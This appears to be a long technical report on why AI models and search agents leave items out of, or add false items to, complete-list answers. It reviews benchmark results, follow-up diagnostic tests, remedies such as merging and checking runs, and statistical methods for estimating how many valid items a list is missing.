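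In August, OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, tested four models with four search providers and limits of 1, 5 or 25 turns. Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy, 77.0%, with the 25-turn limit. This is 11 points above the best January result if accuracy means the share of fully correct answers, or 5 points below the best January result if it means F1.

The search setup also made a large difference in *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which scored research reports on how much of a hidden checklist drawn from Wikipedia they covered. Qwen3.8 Max covered 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia with the researchers' tools. Restricting the search to Wikipedia may itself have helped, because the checklist came from there.

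Claude Opus 5 had the highest coverage of the 16 agents, at 57.0%. The agents received only a broad research question, so an uncovered point is not always strictly an omission. But the fixed copy of Wikipedia is also useful for complete-list questions, because every model searches the same pages and testers can check the saved records to see which evidence each model found.

### WideSearch

In each of the 200 tasks in *WideSearch*, half in English and half in Chinese, an agent has to fill in a table from the web. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue, and its reference table has 533 rows. The researchers removed tasks that a model could complete from memory and those that a person could finish in less than 10 minutes or by consulting fewer than 10 web pages. In a sample of 100 of the remaining tasks, people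 spent an average of 2.3 hours and consulted an average of 44 pages per task.

Agents almost never produced a perfect table. The best system did so in 5.1% of its attempts, and people working alone did so in 20% of a smaller sample. One wrong cell among hundreds makes an attempt fail, so precision and recall are more informative. The table gives precision, then recall, for individual cells.

| Model | One agent | Several agents |
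|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 / 0.48 | 0.67 / 0.55 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.59 |

Recall was lower than precision for every system in both languages. When a main agent divided the task among several others, recall rose by 5 to 7 points in these four models and precision by 1 to 4. Some of the gain may come from more searching, because Claude ran about 28 searches per task instead of 8.

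The scores were much lower for whole rows. A single Claude agent had a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.31. Agents often found the right concert or company but got one of its details wrong.

Kimi K2 attempted each task up to 128 times. Its best attempt at each task averaged an F1 of nearly 80% on individual cells, but it produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of the tasks. It could usually find any one fact but not all of them in the same attempt. These models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

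Four failures by Gemini 2.5 Pro show how items were lost:

| Task | What the agent did | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top universities, with application deadlines and fees | Searched only for the rankings | Missed source |
| Economic growth of each sub-Saharan African country | Searched once, found mainly regional totals and gave up | Missed source |
| Minimum grades for civil engineering degrees | Gave Harvard the figure from the University of Houston's page | Unsupported entry |
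| Entrance fees for US national parks in June 2025 | Found nothing and invented a fee of $15 for the Everglades | Unsupported entry |

These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show which loss is most common. The tasks also required each agent to identify many items but not to reason much about each one. The tasks in *DeepWideSearch* (2025) required both, and agents completed only 2.39% of them on average.

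### MoNaCo: what remains when the sources are supplied

Giving a model every document it needs is one way to separate omissions caused by missed sources from those that happen later. *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,315 questions that need an average of 43 Wikipedia pages each. One asks which of Gabriel García Márquez's books are based on real historical events. Two models answered from memory, with 20 passages from a keyword search, and with all the right documents. The table gives precision, then recall.

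| Model | From memory | Keyword search | All the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.67 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.57 |

Even with no missed sources, recall was below 0.60. The remaining errors came from reading and reasoning, but not all of them were omissions from a list, because almost half the questions require an operation such as counting, averaging or finding a maximum. A model can read every page correctly and still answer these questions wrong.

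Both models did worse with keyword search than with no search. Twenty passages can't cover a question that needs dozens of pages, and the models seem to have relied on them despite instructions to ignore irrelevant ones. Wolfson and colleagues didn't test agents, which can search again when the first results are poor.

The researchers had 15 models answer from memory, and all of them had higher precision than recall. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.60. The researchers also had GPT-4o answer, also from memory, the 8,549 shorter list questions that arose as steps in answering the main ones.

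| Valid items | Questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 4,812 | 68.9% | 61.1% |
| 6 to 10 | 1,312 | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| 11 to 20 | 1,064 | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 21 to 100 | 1,206 | 80.1% | 53.5% |
| 101 to 500 | 137 | 79.8% | 27.6% |
| More than 500 | 18 | 80.8% | 2.5% |

GPT-4o's precision was highest on the longest lists, where its recall was lowest. A user who spot-checked the entries would have found these lists the most reliable, even though GPT-4o had left out nearly all of the valid items. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

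### A finance test with changing answers

*LiveSearch* (2026) tests six models on financial questions, such as a company's closing share price on the latest trading day. The models could search the web but had no professional financial tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 74.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure the accuracy of answers, not precision and recall, so they don't show how often an agent would leave companies off a list. A program recalculates the reference answer for each date while the wording of the question stays the same. A tester could use the same method for a list that changes often, such as every company above a certain market value.

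### TaxoBench

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents find the papers that experts cite. The reference lists come from 72 published surveys of research on language models and contain 3,815 papers, or about 53 per survey. Seven agents searched for papers on each survey's topic in November and December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall, 20.9%, followed by Gemini with 15.2% and Grok with 12.8%. The other four had less than 7%.

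The researchers later tested three newer agents. The table compares them with o3. The number of cited papers found is recall multiplied by 53.

| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Cited papers found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35.4 | 11.1 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.2 | 11.1 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.4 | 12.6 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171.0 | 13.3 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

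Qwen3.8-Max listed 136 more papers per survey than o3 and found about two more that the experts had cited, or roughly one for every 60 additional entries. Someone who has to screen every paper might reasonably prefer o3's shorter list.

The comparison is not exact. The newer agents received a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title and were told not to copy existing surveys, which may have made their task harder. The 20.9% also seems to come from an above-average run for o3, whose recall averaged 17.8% over three runs.

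Differences in the prompts also make the ranking of the original seven less reliable. Three agents could list only papers available on arXiv, a preprint server. Because of a template error, Gemini's prompt gave the field as "LLM alignment" for every survey.

An agent may have had access to some of the papers it left out. The original Qwen agent listed the source survey itself 77 times across the 72 topics, sometimes more than once in an answer, but it named only 4.4% of the cited papers. The final list doesn't show whether the agent saw the references in those surveys. If it did, the missing papers were unreported items, but if it saw only the surveys' titles, they may have been missed sources.

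### Are uncited papers false entries?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the low precision that most of the papers the agents listed were peripheral. The scores don't establish this, because a paper can be relevant even if the survey doesn't cite it. People writing a survey choose among the papers they know, and another team might choose differently.

Each reference list stops at the survey's publication date, but the scoring counts every paper that an agent lists. A relevant paper published after the survey therefore lowers precision.

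Counting relevant but uncited papers as valid could raise the score considerably. Of o3's 35 papers per survey, about 10 were cited and 25 were not. If a specialist judged 10 of those 25 to be relevant, precision would be 20 ÷ 35, or 57%, instead of 29%. The published figure is best read as the minimum share of relevant papers.

Recall has a firmer basis because experts chose the papers independently of the agents, whereas the reference list in the Alzheimer's dataset search contained only what the chatbots had found. But recall here measures agreement with one survey, not the share of all relevant papers found.

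Whether an uncited paper is an error depends on the question. If the user wants the papers that a particular survey cites, every other paper is a false entry. If the user wants every paper on a subject, the tester needs written criteria for topic and date, and a specialist to apply them to a sample of uncited papers without knowing which agent listed them. A systematic review provides a better reference list for this purpose than an ordinary survey, because its authors set such criteria in advance and apply them to every paper they screen.

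## Finding out why entries are missing or false, and what reduces each error

A model can leave an item off a list because it never learned the item, can't retrieve it, misread the source or the question, or stopped too soon. Precision and recall don't show which of these happened, but the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a model that never learned a fact needs a source, but if it learned the fact and can't retrieve it, asking a different question may be enough.

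### Four follow-up tests

The tester takes the omissions and false entries from the original test and runs four more tests on the same model, in this order:

1. Ask about each missing item on its own, for example: "Can radiotherapy to the breast cause pericarditis? Answer yes or no."
2. Supply a document that names all the valid items and ask for the list again.
3. Ask the model to state the rule that decides what belongs on the list, or to write it as a short program, and apply that rule to the candidates.
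4. Ask for the list several more times, changing the order requested and any examples in the question.

| Test | If the model now gets the item right | If it still gets the item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Item on its own | It probably has the fact but failed to recall it or write it down | It lacks the fact or applies the condition differently |
| Source supplied | It lacked the fact or couldn't recall it | It has trouble reading, applying the condition or writing out the list |
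| Rule instead of list | It understands the condition but applies it badly when writing a list | It misunderstood the question |
| New order or examples | The omission depends on how the list develops, so more runs should help | More runs of the same kind probably won't help |

In ListQA, giving Claude Opus 4.6 the source page removed most of its errors, which suggests that the model lacked those facts or couldn't recall them.

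The yes-or-no questions need a control, because a model that answers yes to everything would accept every missing item whether or not it could recognize it as correct. The tester should mix in an equal number of plausible wrong items. If the model accepts 8 of 10 missing side effects and 2 of 10 wrong ones, it can recognize most of the missing effects. If it accepts 8 of each, its answers are no evidence that it can tell missing effects from wrong ones.

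The same questions help to explain false entries. If a model lists cystitis but rejects it when asked about it alone, asking the model to check each entry could have removed it. If the model accepts cystitis again, the entries need to be checked against a source, because the model would repeat its mistake.

Even simple yes-or-no answers can change with the wording. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven older models whether a word or number belonged to a set of three or four listed in the question. Accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9% across the models, over more than 60 million questions. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that "East" was not among Hearts, Clubs and Spades, but got it wrong when Spades came before Clubs. Five of the seven models wrongly accepted an item removed from the set, such as Diamonds, more often than an item from a different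 set. The wrong items in a control should therefore be closely related to the right ones, and the tester should ask each question in more than one wording.

### Judging items and listing them

*Judging Is Not Enumerating*, by Chen and colleagues, compares two ways of asking a model about the same items. In one, the model judges a single candidate at a time. In the other, it has to produce the whole set of valid answers. The study used four kinds of task:

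- **Words:** the model sees 15 English words and a rule, such as "has at least eight letters".
- **Numbers:** the model sees a list of whole numbers and a rule, such as "is prime".
- **Synonyms:** the model sees a definition and has to name every word with that meaning. The reference list comes from WordNet.
- **Program tests:** the model writes tests that should accept every correct solution to a programming problem and reject the wrong ones.

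In the word and number tasks, the model is given every candidate and a program computes the reference list, so a low score can't be due to poor recall or gaps in that list. The table gives F1 scores for judging, then for listing, without extended reasoning.

| Model | Words | Numbers | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.60 / 0.26 | 0.94 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.25 |
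| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 / 0.48 | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.60 / 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.19 |

Every model was better at judging than at listing. On words, larger models did better at both tasks, but the gap between judging and listing stayed at 0.25 or more. Newer models run without reasoning also showed a gap on words. GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 and 0.88.

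The synonym scores are harder to interpret because listing requires the model to produce words, while judging only requires it to assess the words it is shown. Synonyms missing from WordNet also lower the precision of the lists. Recall on this task rose from 0.23 for the smallest model to 0.58 for the largest, an improvement that the F1 scores obscure.

In the program tests, the four Qwen models judged solutions with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90, but the tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions. This failure has a different cause: in a closer study of the 14B model, most of the tests ran properly but expected the wrong output.

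The format of the answer explains part of the gap on words. The 14B model's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.53 when it marked each of the 15 words as valid or not instead of writing a list. Marking words removes the need to copy them or decide when to stop, but the score was still well below the 0.76 for judging words one at a time. In the list format, 42% of the words the smallest model gave weren't among the 15 it had been shown, compared with 1% for the 14B model.

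Chen and colleagues call omission the dominant error, but on the word task, Qwen2.5-7B made slightly more false entries than omissions. It wrote an average of 5.5 words per list when an average of 4.9 valid words existed, and the difference equals the average number of false entries minus the average number of omissions. A version of the same model without instruction training wrote 8.5 words per list, which means it added even more false entries.

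The main evidence that omissions are more common than extra answers comes from a service that produces school tests. A commercial grader checked the service's model-written answer keys and found 316 omissions and 33 extra answers. But when it rechecked questions of this type that it had marked as failed, it confirmed only 25% of its verdicts, so the ratio is uncertain.

### Writing the rule instead of the list

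The same models did almost perfectly when Chen and colleagues asked them for a short Python program that applied the rule to each word. The three smaller Qwen models reached an F1 of 0.98 to 1.00 this way, compared with 0.26 to 0.48 when they wrote the lists directly. They could write the rule correctly as code but couldn't reliably apply it to 15 words in a single pass.

The question had already stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code. Nobody can write a comparable rule for all the side effects of a drug, but many other lists do follow one. If a hospital wants a list of every patient over 65 who takes warfarin, asking the model to write a database query is better than having it read the records and write out the names.

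Extended reasoning had a similar effect when a rule was available. On 120 word lists, GPT-5.1's F1 for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and the remaining gap of 0.008 was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.96, with a remaining gap of 0.035. A reasoning model can apply the rule to one word at a time before writing the list.

Reasoning helped less consistently on the program tests, where the models had to work out the expected outputs. Opus improved from 0.65 to 0.86, while GPT-5.1 went from 0.56 to 0.48, a drop within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues didn't test reasoning on synonyms, so their study doesn't show whether reasoning closes the gap when a model has to recall the items.

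### Reviewing a list with planted errors

When asked to review a list, models are better at removing wrong entries than at finding missing ones. Chen and colleagues added two wrong words to one copy of each correct answer key and removed two valid words from another. They then asked models what should be removed or added.

| Reviewer and task | Extra words caught | Missing words found |
|---|---|---|
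| Qwen2.5-7B, synonyms | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, synonyms | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, synonyms | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1, synonyms | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, words | 94% | 64% |

Some of the apparent success came from making many changes. When the key was already correct, the 72B model suggested an average of 5.5 additions, compared with about 1 for the two smaller models. GPT-5.1 added at least one word to 54% of the correct keys on the word task and 84% on the synonym task. It removed at least one word from about 65% of them on each task.

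Subtracting these false alarms leaves GPT-5.1 with a detection rate of 0.30 for extra words and 0.09 for missing ones on the word task. On synonyms, the rates are 0.20 and −0.27. The negative rate shows a problem with the correction. Any needless addition to a correct key counts as a false alarm, but a success requires the exact missing word, so the correction probably understates how well GPT-5.1 finds omissions. Even without the correction, every reviewer detected extra words more often than missing ones, including on the word task, where GPT-5.1 could find the missing words by checking the 15 candidates.

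### Facts that a model has but can't recall

When a model writes a list from memory, it may leave out items it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models store facts they fail to recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage that comes before the fact in the article and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two asking for the club and two for the band. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts.

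The researchers asked each of 13 models every question eight times. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. With reasoning, that share fell to 11% or 12%.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored most rare facts but often failed to recall them. For the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, it had stored 94.5% of the facts but, without reasoning, could recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. Reversing the question caused no such drop in a multiple-choice test, where models could see the answer.

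Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models built for reasoning had failed to recall, but no more than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This supports the order of the follow-up tests, in which a tester checks whether the model has stored the fact before trying longer reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues used questions with one answer, so their percentages don't predict recall on lists. Their requirement of four correct answers is stricter than a list question, which tests recall in only one direction, but a list question gives no separate hint for each item. They also used only Wikipedia, and models may have stored fewer facts from specialist sources.

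### Recognizing a word without being able to name it

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied words that a model can't produce from a definition. They gave each of six open models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and allowed 21 attempts at each. A model failed on a word if none of its attempts contained an acceptable answer. This happened for 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, depending on the model.

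The models could usually pick the missing word from four options. Among the English failures with a clear result, they recognized about 11 words for every one they didn't. But a model can pass this test by choosing the option that best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a similar wrong one, the models chose the substitute 28% to 41% of the time.

The researchers got stronger evidence by supplying a hint, either the first letter of the English word or the first character of the Chinese one, and comparing the results with 20 more attempts without a hint.

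| Share of the failed words that the model then produced | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". When it was told that the word began with "u", it gave the right answer in all 20 attempts. Asking a model to think step by step, without giving it a hint, also raised the success rate by 31 percentage points in English and 6 in Chinese.

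These results don't show whether the hint helps the model recall the word or makes it search for any word that fits both the definition and the letter. The method also seems specific to vocabulary, because on 300 facts of other kinds, the first letter recovered only 2.0% of the answers. For a drug or side effect, yes-or-no questions with controls are therefore a better test than first letters. Asking the model whether it knows the word isn't a reliable test either, because its answers didn't distinguish the words it could recognize from those it couldn't.

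### Lists learned in a fixed order

People usually write the German states in alphabetical order and the planets by distance from the sun. *The Canonical Order Problem* (Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models depend on such orders. It used 37 stable lists, from the 6 Nobel Prize categories to 267 popes, and started the model's answer in four ways. The table gives the average F1 for two sizes of Gemma 3, an open model.

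| Start of the list | 12B, under 15 items | 12B, 15 to 50 | 12B, over 50 | 27B, under 15 items | 27B, 15 to 50 | 27B, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No items given | 92.5% | 89.7% | 80.9% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| First item in the usual order | 92.2% | 87.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| One random item | 90.1% | 83.3% | 72.8% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 81.6% |
| Several random items | 84.7% | 73.9% | 48.2% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 57.5% |

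Giving the models several random items from the list lowered the score in every column, most of all on long lists. For example, the 12B model could usually list all 16 German states from scratch, but when given 9 of them at random, it tended to leave out Bremen. Giving the first item helped smaller models considerably but made little consistent difference to these two.

The researchers also looked inside the 12B model as it listed Formula 1 world champions. Three champions missing from the answer ranked high among the candidates early in the list but never ranked first, so the model never wrote them. A model can therefore omit an item it came close to writing at several steps. This result comes from one list and one model, but it helps explain why a different starting point or another run can bring back a missing item.

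The results matter for anyone who gives a model a partial list and asks what else belongs on it. The partial list may come from a patient's memory or an old spreadsheet, in no particular order. It is safer to ask the model for the whole list from scratch, in its usual order if it has one, and then merge the two lists with a program.

### Is there a limit to how complete and accurate a model can be?

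Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, in one mathematical setting, it is usually impossible for a model to learn to produce every valid output and no invalid one.

The setting has an infinite set of valid strings (pieces of text). The model doesn't know this set, but it knows a collection of candidate sets, possibly infinite, that includes the right one. It learns from random examples, all of them valid, and every valid string has some chance of appearing. The theorem concerns two goals as the number of examples grows:

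- **Consistency:** the probability that the model can output only valid strings that were not among its examples approaches 1.
- **Breadth:** the probability that the model can output every valid string that was not among its examples approaches 1.

For most collections of candidate sets, no model in a large class can achieve both goals. The class includes models that predict the next token, as language models do.

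Suppose the valid items are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. However many examples a model sees, some numbers won't have appeared, and each of those might be the exception or might just not have come up yet. The model therefore risks a false entry if it includes them all and an omission if it leaves any out.

The result depends on all the examples being valid. If the model also learns from invalid strings marked as invalid, it can achieve both goals for any collection that can be numbered one by one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that consistency alone is achievable for any such collection without invalid examples.

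Later work loosened the demand for complete coverage. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes the theorem's notion of breadth as stricter than newer ones based on density, roughly the share of the valid strings that a model covers. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) shows that if a model must eventually produce only valid strings, and the examples eventually include every valid string, the highest density it can guarantee is one half.

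Allowing false entries doesn't always help. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection for which the density stays at zero no matter how much invalid output the model is allowed to produce.

These results don't set a minimum error rate for any particular model. They concern infinite sets and worst cases, but most complete-list questions have a finite answer that a model can learn or read from a source. Missing a single string out of infinitely many also counts as a failure of breadth, so the theorem doesn't imply that errors must be common. A company can't cite it to explain why its model left out 10 of 25 side effects.

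### Matching remedies to causes

The results of the follow-up tests suggest which remedy to try first.

| What the tests show | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the fact but doesn't recall it | Extended reasoning, or a separate question for each subcategory | New false entries |
| The model lacks the fact | A source document or a supplied vocabulary | The model inherits gaps in the source |
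| The model knows the rule but lists badly | A program that applies the rule | One mistake in the rule affects many items |
| Different runs omit different items | Several runs merged | More false entries and duplicates |
| The model rejects its false entries when asked about them | A check on each entry | The check removes valid entries too |

In ListQA, reasoning raised precision more than recall. The benchmark by Le Bronnec and Yokota covers diagnosis, molecule design, software repair, bug finding and evidence search. Across these five tasks, reasoning improved the quality of single answers in 44 of 60 comparisons, but it increased the number of different useful results from several answers in only 36. A tester who plans to merge runs should therefore measure the merged list with and without reasoning.

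Asking a separate question about each subcategory, such as early, late and rare effects, gives the model a more specific cue and a shorter list to complete. There is little evidence so far that this helps. Bui and colleagues found that separate questions helped with award winners, but they didn't publish recall and precision. Each question also gives the model another chance to make something up, so it should be free to answer "none".

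If the list consists of combinations, a program can produce them all. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) had four models find the sensors, controllers and actuators (parts that move or switch something) in technical documents and describe ways those parts could fail. On their own, the models described an average of 4 unsafe scenarios per document. When a program combined the parts with each type of failure, the average was 111. These counts don't show how many scenarios were valid.

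Supplying a vocabulary can reduce both omissions and false entries. In the radiotherapy study, the clinicians' list raised recall and precision for every model, while a quota lowered precision without reliably raising recall. A vocabulary mainly prevents fabricated entries, but a model can still choose a real term that doesn't meet the condition, as happened with the medical codes.

### Merging several runs and checking the entries

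Chen and Fleming measured how merging and checking affected lists of parts from 100 patents. They used four models that are now old: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen VL-Max. They asked each model for the complete list with up to four different prompts and combined the answers. The models then checked every entry against the patent, merged different names for the same part, and kept the entries that got at least half the votes.

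| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Two runs merged | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Three runs merged | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Four runs merged | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Four runs merged, four checks per entry | 0.81 | 0.74 |

For a document with 20 valid parts, these averages correspond to roughly the following lists.

| Method | Valid parts listed | Omissions | False or duplicate entries |
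|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| Four runs merged | 18 | 2 | 91 |
| Four runs merged and checked | 16 | 4 | 6 |

Merging recovered five valid parts but added 81 unwanted entries. Many of these were probably parts already listed under another name, since Chen and Fleming attribute the low precision mainly to duplicates. Checking then removed 85 of the 91 unwanted entries and two of the valid parts. The final list was better than a single run on both measures, but if losing those two parts is unacceptable, a person should review the merged list instead.

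The second run brought most of the gain in recall. Four runs reached a measured recall of 0.92, but would have reached 1 − 0.34⁴ = 0.99 if each run missed items independently. The runs tend to miss some of the same items, so adding runs will not make the list complete.

Merging runs helps only if the runs differ. A simple way to make them differ is to raise the temperature, which makes word choice more random. In Le Bronnec and Yokota's five tasks, raising it from 0.6 to 1.2 increased the number of distinct useful results in 38 of 40 comparisons, although the quality of single answers fell in 25 of them.

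Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for something different gave mixed results, so separate runs are the safer default. This method increased coverage by an average of 8% when the model searched for evidence, with gains in all eight comparisons. It reduced coverage in all eight comparisons for software repair and in most for diagnosis.

Checking also works less well when the model has only its own knowledge to check against. Chen and colleagues merged ten lists from the same model and had that model judge each entry. They label the results as coming from the word task, but the scores fit the synonym task, so precision is probably too low throughout. For Qwen2.5-7B, merging raised recall from 0.34 to 0.55 and lowered precision from 0.19 to 0.10. After the check, recall was 0.49 and precision was 0.16. In three of the four models, F1 after the check was lower than for a single list.

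The models in the patent study could look up each part in the document, but those in the synonym test had to rely on the knowledge that had produced the false entries. Checking is therefore most useful when each entry comes with a passage or database record that the checker can read.

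## Checking completeness without a reference list

Most people who ask a model for a complete list have nothing to compare it with. A doctor who gets a list of 40 trials can look up each one and delete those that don't belong, but can't tell from the list whether any are missing. People's impressions of completeness are also unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers searched a set of documents by keyword. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they found about 20%.

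### Comparing two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. The share of marked fish in the second sample is roughly the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

The same reasoning works for lists. Suppose one run of a model finds 40 valid items and another finds 35, with 28 in common. The first run found 28 of the 35 items in the second, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all valid items, the total is 40 ÷ 0.80 = 50. In one step:

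- estimated total = items in first run × items in second run ÷ items in both = 40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50

Together, the runs found 47 different items, about 94% of the estimated total.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930, with a correction by Chapman in 1951. Chapman's version adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives an estimated total of 49.9 items here. The upper end of its 95% interval is about 54, so the 47 items could be only about 87% of the total.

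Even that range depends on four conditions, which *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out. The full set of items must stay the same, every item must have an equal chance of appearing, the two samples must be independent, and items must be matched between the samples without errors. Two runs of the same model rarely meet the equal-chance and independence conditions.

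### Famous items make a list look complete

Suppose there are really 68 valid items, 28 famous and 40 obscure, and both runs favor the famous ones.

| | Valid items | First run | Second run | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 28 | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| Obscure | 40 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 68 | 40 | 35 | 28 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 50. The 47 items found look like 94% of the total but are only 69% of it.

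A tester who can sort the items into famous and obscure ones can apply the formula to each group and get the right answer, 28 and 40. However, the estimate of 40 is fragile because it depends on three shared items, and would rise to 60 if there were only two.

Estimates based on overlap have had large errors when some items were easier to find than others. In 1998, researchers estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines. A 2004 reanalysis of the data that allowed for some pages being easier to find gave an estimate about 2.5 times as high.

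The estimate can also be too high. If a researcher asks for early side effects in one run and late ones in the other, the two lists will have few items in common. It is better to ask the same question of two very different sources, such as a model and a specialist who searches a database.

Different statistical models can also give different estimates from the same lists. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes estimates of how many articles two literature reviews had missed. One method gave 82 and 140, and another gave 127 and 188. The overlap between lists may not be enough to show which estimate to trust. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested such estimates on the activity logs of AI agents and found that they can fail without any sign in the result.

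### False entries and missed synonyms

Suppose each run in the first example also has 10 false entries, and the two runs share none of them. A tester who didn't check for false entries would estimate 50 × 45 ÷ 28 ≈ 80 items instead of 50. If both runs had the same 10 false entries, the estimate would be about 59. An entry that appears in both runs can therefore still be false.

A study of mathematical code, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), measured this effect by comparing a text search with a complete index of 88,003 uses. In that design, the estimated total was too high by a factor of 1 ÷ precision, so a search with a precision of 0.80 would overstate the total by 25%.

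Missed synonyms have a similar effect because they hide part of the overlap. If the tester fails to recognize 4 of the 28 shared items, the estimate rises from 50 to 58. The tester therefore has to check the entries and merge duplicate names before counting anything.

### Items that appear only once or twice

With more than two runs, the tester can count how many runs each item appears in. An item that appears in only one of ten runs came close to not appearing at all. If there are many such items, the model could probably list others that it hasn't yet.

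Suppose ten runs produce 300 valid entries that name 60 different items. Twelve items appear in exactly one run and eight in exactly two. Two estimates follow:

- **Good-Turing:** the chance that the next valid entry is new is about 12 ÷ 300 = 4%. A run of 30 entries should therefore add about 1.2 new items.
- **Chao:** the number of unseen items is at least about 9/10 × 12² ÷ (2 × 8) = 8.1, so the 60 items are at most about 88% of the total.

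The factor 9/10 is the number of runs minus one, divided by the number of runs. It belongs to a version of the formula called Chao2. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) explains that this version suits samples that each contain several items. If no item appears exactly twice, the formula divides by zero and the tester needs a corrected one.

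Chao's formula gives a minimum number of unseen items and therefore a maximum for completeness. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses a Chao estimate to judge how much of a repertoire of Latin chants a catalog already covers.

Invented entries are especially harmful here because many of them appear only once. Ten invented entries that each appear once would raise the number of items seen once from 12 to 22, and the Chao estimate of unseen items from 8 to 27.

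The estimated total also depends on how strictly outputs are grouped into items. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped model outputs by shared words. With strict grouping, nearly every output counted as a new item and the total seemed unlimited. With looser grouping, the same data gave totals of about 190 to 550, depending on the task.

Even a perfect estimate from repeated runs covers only what the model might eventually list. A side effect the model has never learned won't appear in any run, and counting the items that appear only once can't reveal it.

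### Estimating what a model has not yet listed

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used this approach to estimate how many theorems and diseases nine models could name. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model for a list many times.
2. Remove false entries with the help of outside sources.
3. Merge different names for the same item.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
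5. Use these counts to predict how many new items would appear in further queries.

The researchers asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They checked the theorems against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and the diseases against the Human Disease Ontology, a catalog of 11,872 diseases.

For the last step, they used a smoothed form of the Good-Turing estimate. If *n*ₛ is the number of items that appeared exactly *s* times, the predicted number of new items in *t* times as many further queries is:

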